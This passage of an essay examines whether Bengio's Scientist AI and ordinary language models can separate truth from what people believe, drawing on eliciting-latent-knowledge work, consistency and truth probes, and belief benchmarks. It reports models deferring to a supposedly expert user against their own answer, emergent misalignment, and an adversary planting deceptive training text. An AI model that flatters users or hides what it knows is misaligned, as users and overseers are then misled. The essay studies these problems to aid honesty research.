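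That explanation depends on having other evidence. For centuries, European doctors taught that bleeding a patient could cure a fever. Suppose doctors come to agree on a treatment in 90 per cent of cases where it works and 30 per cent of cases where it does not. Their agreement then favours the treatment by 3 to 1, however many textbooks repeat their view. If the odds were even beforehand, the Predictor should give "bleeding cures fevers" a probability of 75 per cent. This would be an error, but Bengio and colleagues would still count it as honest if it followed from the evidence and the prior without being shaped by any aim.

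In a worse failure, the variable comes to stand for what doctors believe. "Doctors believe that bleeding cures fevers" also compresses the data, since one shared belief explains thousands of textbooks. The assumption that facts dominate explanations does not rule this out, because any property of the world other than a communication act counts as factual, including a widespread belief. The rule that "*x* is true" must be among the hypotheses does not rule it out either, because the system could explain every textbook by the belief and barely use the variable for the cure.

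The right evidence would lead to different answers under the two meanings. Suppose hospital records show no benefit from bleeding, and such records are 60 times as likely if the treatment does not work as if it does.

| What the system learns | Probability if the variable stands for the cure | Probability if it stands for medical opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors agree that bleeding works | 75% | near 100% |
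| A thousand more textbooks repeat the claim | 75% | near 100% |
| Hospital records show no benefit, but doctors do not change their minds | about 5% | near 100% |
| A ruler bans the teaching, and doctors stop believing it for that reason alone | 75% | near 0% |

If the training data contain nothing like the last two rows, the data about bleeding can't separate the meanings. Semantic anchoring can help, because the word "cures" also appears in statements about other treatments, some of which researchers have tested. A meaning that followed test results for those treatments but opinion for bleeding would need an extra clause, like the date in the definition of "grue", so its definition would be longer.

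The variable for any claim might instead stand for whether well-informed people would accept it, a more uniform meaning that avoids that penalty. Well-informed people accept the results of trials, so this meaning agrees with the facts wherever there have been good trials, and with opinion elsewhere. It may also add little complexity, because the Predictor already needs a model of human opinion to predict communication acts.

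Bengio and colleagues can best reply that factual wording also covers records about which nobody has an opinion, such as one instrument reading among millions or the output of a long computation. A variable for informed opinion would fit these records badly unless it had a special clause for raw data. This makes semantic anchoring plausible for claims closely connected with measurement. It is much weaker support for claims about what people want or why a government fell, because Bengio acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that testimony is usually all there is in such areas. Bengio and colleagues rely on the required variables to give the Predictor practice with factual wording there, but that practice comes from explaining what people say, which is where truth and opinion are hardest to separate.

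### Eliciting latent knowledge

AI safety researchers call a general form of this difficulty the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described it in 2021 with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, which the owners can see only through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the system may contain the information that the diamond is gone, while the owners see nothing wrong. The owners would like to train the system to report that information. But they can grade its answers only in cases they can check, and in those cases a system that predicts what the owners would conclude from the picture scores as well as one that reports the truth.

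So two readings of the system's answers fit all the training examples but differ in the cases that matter, as "gold" and its rivals did for the stones. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states this problem mathematically and shows that in some circumstances developers can give a system an incentive to answer honestly by providing correct feedback during training. But developers who share their culture's mistakes cannot give correct feedback about them.

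Bengio's main reply is that the unobserved variables in Scientist AI are sentences, whereas those in the original problem are anonymous patterns inside a network that nobody knows how to locate. A user can ask about a sentence directly, and people can understand sentences they have never seen before because they know the words. The Explainer also has to state which hypotheses an answer relies on, and the training objective penalises probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. These features make it easier to find the relevant variable and inspect the reasoning, but the variable for *x* could still follow informed opinion about *x* rather than *x* itself, since informed opinion can also be named in ordinary language and is usually fairly consistent.

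The authors describe their design as a partial mitigation of the problem and allow that a network might contain beliefs that it cannot express as statements. The guarantee in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) is that, with enough data and computing power, the system's confident answers would be reliable, though it might fail to report some truths that it could have deduced.

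This argument covers only statements that follow from the data, and most interesting statements do not. Bengio therefore suggests asking about probabilities. Even when it is uncertain whether harm will occur, the question of whether the evidence gives it a probability between 90 and 95 per cent has a definite mathematical answer. That answer can still mislead if the evidence does, as it would for the doctors. It is also about harm in the user's sense only if the variable for harm represents what the user means by "harm".

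When asked at the same talk which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named this point about meaning. Bengio had arguments that a latent variable's meaning should not drift, but said "I can't completely rule out" that it would. Bengio proposed testing whether the variables' meanings match an ordinary language model's interpretation of them. Such tests could detect a variable whose meaning had become bizarre, but they are less suited to detecting one that had drifted towards common opinion, because an ordinary language model learned its meanings from what people say.

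Another audience member suggested that an adversary who knew about the rewriting step could plant deceptive text to exploit it. Bengio replied that planted text would enter as a communication act, and that the people running the process would have to secure it. Bengio and colleagues later accepted that this gives only partial protection, because an attacker might corrupt the rewriting program or distort the training data as a whole.

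### Proposed tests and results so far

Bengio and colleagues say that builders should test the assumptions about meaning wherever they can. They propose minimal pairs, which are questions that differ in just one respect. For example, one question might ask whether the Flat Earth Society said that the Earth accelerates upward, and the other whether the Earth does accelerate upward. The first should get a probability near 100 per cent and the second near zero. Other pairs would check that rephrasing or translating a question doesn't change the answer, that contradictory statements do not both get high probabilities, and that a statement gets at least as high a probability as any statement that entails it. Bengio and colleagues also want tests in subjects where the training data contain mostly communication acts. They suggest reading samples of the Explainer's hypotheses to check whether facts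 dominate explanations.

A system that repeated whatever it had read most often would fail many of these tests, but one whose variables stood for informed opinion could pass nearly all of them. Well-informed people reject the Flat Earth Society's claim, give the same answer in French as in English, and mostly avoid contradicting themselves. Consistency is not enough to rule out such a system, just as the consistency of the astrologer's theory did not show that Mars governs anyone. To detect it, testers would need questions on which informed opinion is wrong and whose right answers they know from another source. The proposal's list of tests does not include such questions.

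LawZero has not yet reported results from these tests. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the theory in July, described the experiments as proposals. In late November, LawZero's research page listed no experiments on contextualization or factual latents, but the page was out of date and also omitted the July paper. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero planned to train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion adjustable numbers, and to retrain existing language models on the rewritten data. The mathematical guarantees require training from scratch, so success with a retrained model would support the method but would not meet the conditions of the proof. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

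## Do language models separate what is true from what people say?

Since 2022, researchers have tested whether ordinary language models represent truth separately from what people say. When a model processes a sentence, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate from these numbers whether the sentence is true. If the probe succeeds, something in the activations distinguishes the true sentences from the false ones. The probe may be detecting what well-informed people accept rather than what is true, because in most tests the true sentences are also the ones those people accept.

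### Looking for truth without an answer key

Most probes learn from sentences that people have labelled true or false, so they can pick up the labellers' mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by relying on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has four steps:

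1. Write out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which answer it has been given.
4. Adjust the probe to minimise a penalty for inconsistent or undecided answers.

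If the probe gives the "Yes" version a probability *p*⁺ of being true and the "No" version a probability *p*⁻, the penalty for that question is

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first part of the penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when either probability is 0. Without the second part, a probe could avoid any penalty by outputting 0.5 every time. For the question "Is stone 10 gold?", probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while probabilities of 1 and 0 give none.

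Across five models and ten sets of questions, probes trained without labels were right 71.2 per cent of the time, and probes trained with labels 83.7 per cent. The models' own answers were right 67.2 per cent of the time, after a correction for any tendency to favour one answer. Burns and colleagues also began prompts with wrongly answered questions, to encourage further wrong answers. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's accuracy on that model did not fall (82.1 per cent before, 83.8 per cent after), so the activations still contained right answers when the model gave wrong ones.

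Most of the questions were about a passage of text, such as whether a film review was positive, rather than matters on which whole communities have been wrong. So the results show that these models represent correct answers, but do not show that they represent truth as distinct from informed opinion. The penalty also does not determine which of the probe's answers mean "yes", and Dawid and Skene's method has the same limitation with its labels. Burns and colleagues scored each probe under whichever labelling made it more accurate.

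### Why any set of answers passes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the penalty does not favour the truth. A probe can follow any rule that assigns "yes" or "no" to each question, however arbitrary. When the rule assigns "yes", the probe gives the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0, and it does the reverse when the rule assigns "no". The two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so the penalty is zero for every question.

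For the row of stones, a probe that answers "yes" only for stones 1 to 9 is right every time and incurs no penalty. A probe that repeats the speaker's verdicts, and so also answers "yes" for stone 10, incurs no penalty either. Nor does a probe that answers "yes" for exactly the stones in any one of the million or so other sets. Probes that give less extreme probabilities have the same problem. Replacing both probabilities for a question with one minus their value reverses the probe's answer but, under a slightly corrected version of the penalty, leaves the total unchanged.

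The proof resembles the model-theoretic argument, in which almost any consistent theory is true on some interpretation. In both cases, truth meets the condition, but so does nearly everything else. The condition here is even easier to meet because it connects each statement only to its own negation, so a probe could answer "yes" to both "Is stone 10 gold?" and "Is stone 10 pyrite?". Even if a designer penalised such combinations, a probe that followed somebody's coherent but false opinions would still pass.

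The proof does not show that a simple probe can express every rule, or that training would find the strange rules. Farquhar and colleagues argue that what training finds depends on which feature of the activations is most prominent. Prominence therefore plays the role that naturalness plays for Lewis, but the most prominent feature need not be truth.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Many of them had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", some with perfect accuracy.

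A more realistic version added a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have been detecting opinions at all. Each prompt contained "positive" or "negative" in two places, Alice's opinion and the proposed answer, and a probe could get the same results by detecting whether the two words matched.

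Their third test ruled out that shortcut. The model had to identify the topic of a text after reading examples in which Alice answered similar questions. Alice disliked capitalism, so she answered wrongly when a text was about a company and correctly otherwise. The final text did not include her answer. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, although they did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. Two other methods that use no labels mostly gave the right answer.

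This is evidence that a model can represent both the correct answer and something close to a person's opinion, and that a researcher cannot tell from consistency which of them a probe has found. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem, because a model would predict internet text better if it represented the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, and those beliefs are often as consistent as the truth.

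### What newer probes find

Researchers have since worked mainly with labelled statements. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers a reason why a text predictor might represent truth. Each example in its artificial training data contains two statements, either both accurate or both random. A model that can tell whether the first statement is accurate can therefore predict the second more easily. But only a small fraction of the examples are random, so the accurate answer is also the most common one. A model could therefore do equally well by representing whether a statement agrees with what most texts say.

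Probes now distinguish plain facts from falsehoods very well. Researchers usually report the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a probe fitted to Qwen3-32B and applied unchanged to fifteen models fine-tuned from it. It scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on new statements. The probe is less useful when false alarms must be rare, because at a threshold that accepted 1 per cent of false statements, it typically accepted only half of the true ones.

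Each of the fifteen models had learned to accept one of four conflicting accounts of the world. The study used the probe to measure how strongly each model favoured its own account over the others. This measurement assumes that the probe tracks what a model has learned, whether or not that is true.

Probes are less dependable when a model has to work out whether a statement is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In the early layers of one model, these probes classified almost all true negated statements as false and almost all false ones as true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Counting was harder. On statements about how many of five listed cities are in a given country, a probe trained on the two-city version scored 0.57, while one trained on five-city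 statements scored 0.82. So the activations did separate true from false, but in a way the two-city probe had not learned to detect. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, using five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and descriptions of ethical or unethical conduct. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. This is strong evidence that the model has a general representation of correctness, but weaker evidence that it represents truth about the world, because the test counts "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, although it is true only of what Tolkien wrote.

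The same probes largely failed when the model deferred to a user. Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked again after a supposedly expert user had suggested an answer. They compared cases in which the model switched to the user's answer with cases in which it kept its own. Probes trained on the five kinds of statement could hardly tell these cases apart, with scores of about 0.55. The probes did no better when a prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so that true statements counted as lies. This failure matters less, since a probe that tracked truth itself should fail that test.

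A probe trained on all the types of data together worked well on all of them, including answers that deferred to a user. The model therefore represents the difference between an honest answer and a flattering one, but a probe trained on facts alone misses it. Training the model as a chat assistant seems to make this failure worse, since probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on deferential answers before that training and 0.62 afterwards.

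### Playing Darwin

The clearest test of whether models separate truth from opinion uses beliefs that educated people once held and have since given up. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical figures and five typical people of various periods. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would probably have accepted and another 120 false statements, on similar topics, that the character would probably have rejected. One that Darwin would probably have accepted is that the luminiferous aether, a substance once thought to fill space, transmits light waves.

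Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in each character's voice. The model then identified itself as the character 98 per cent of the time. But the probe scores of falsehoods that the character would have accepted rose by only 0.05, on a scale from 0, the average for false statements, to 1, the average for true ones. When the researchers asked the model whether it was sure of such a claim, it defended it in just 14 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that the model represented today's view of the facts separately from the view it was expressing.

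The separation was incomplete. After fine-tuning, the falsehoods that the character would have accepted scored 0.43, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above the average false statement. Perhaps the probe scores claims as partly true if many people once made them. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may detect how likely a statement is to appear in text. The starting point might also be high because these statements differ in topic from those used to set the scale.

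Other kinds of training changed more than the model's manner of speaking. A more thorough method of character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model then defended the character's false beliefs 62 per cent of the time. The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. The score for falsehoods that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people behind them rose by 0.28. Training can therefore change how a model represents truth.

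All these tests used the modern consensus as the answer key, so a probe that tracked present-day expert opinion would also have rejected the aether.

### "I believe that…"

An interpreter who finds a speaker mistaken has to distinguish what the speaker believes from what is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark that tests whether language models can do this. The benchmark contains 13,000 questions based on 1,000 sentences, half of them true and half altered to be false. Some questions state that a person believes a sentence and ask whether the person believes it. The right answer is yes, whether or not the sentence is true.

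In 2025 Suzgun and colleagues published results for 24 models. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2 per cent of the time when users described their own true beliefs, but 64.4 per cent of the time when the beliefs were false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. If a user said they believed that people use only 10 per cent of their brains, a model might reply that the user did not really believe it.

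The models did much better with other people's beliefs. Newer models, released from May 2024 onwards, correctly attributed false beliefs to someone like "Mary" 95 per cent of the time, compared with 62.6 per cent for the user. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that when a third person's belief was false, accuracy dropped by only 1.6 per cent for newer models and by 15.5 per cent for older ones.

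So the newer models can separate a belief from its truth, and the first-person failures probably reflect a habit of correcting users. Changing the question from "Do I believe" to "Do I really believe" also lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs from 94.2 to 63.6 per cent, although people also use "really" to invite doubt. The models' error was to answer according to the facts when asked what someone believed, which is the reverse of the error that threatens Scientist AI. The benchmark shows only how well models answer, since Suzgun and colleagues scored replies and not activations.

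Stories can also test this ability. In the standard version, a character leaves the room, somebody moves an object from one container to another, and the reader has to say where the character will look for it. The models in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* all answered correctly, but earlier work had found that small changes, such as making the containers transparent, could mislead models. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 models with public weights on this kind of task and found that only 34 per cent were sensitive to what the character could know. Larger models were more sensitive.

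Leading models have improved quickly on harder versions of these tests. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* uses a strict score that requires a model to get every variant of a question right. GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023 and GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, compared with 87.5 for people. These tests again measure how models answer questions, and they show that models increasingly keep track of who believes what.

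### Learning which sources to trust

A model might also learn during training that some sources deserve more trust than others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with a model of 2.8 billion parameters. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Some training texts stated who an alias stood for, and others used the alias in questions and answers about the person, such as an answer that xyz was a queen. Each statement of identity began with one of two random strings, which acted as the names of two sources. One source's statements always agreed with the answers, and the other's never did.

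In a second stage, the model trained on statements about new aliases from both sources, with no questions and answers to check them against. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when they had been introduced by the source that was reliable in the first stage. The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions, and it was larger in larger models. A small model trained from scratch and an image classifier showed a similar effect.

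When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better with a third source it had not seen before than with the reliable one, and they could not explain why. It is also unclear whether the model represents reliability. In the standard set-up, a probe could not predict from the activations for a question which source had introduced the alias. The experiment therefore shows a change in what a model absorbs from its training texts, but not that the model labels particular claims as true or false.

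The model also absorbs a trusted source's mistakes. In a variation, the reliable source was right on 95 per cent of the aliases and the unreliable one was wrong on 95 per cent. The model then gave more weight to a statement's source than to its agreement with the other texts, so it absorbed the reliable source's false statements more than the unreliable source's true ones. Relying on the source is often sensible for a reader who has no other evidence, but here the training data contained the evidence against those false statements.

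In these experiments, a source is "reliable" if it agrees with the rest of the training data. In the example of bleeding as a cure for fever, the model would treat a textbook that repeated the accepted view as reliable, and it might stop treating a hospital that reported no benefit as reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that common misunderstandings could mislead a model because so many texts appear to support them.
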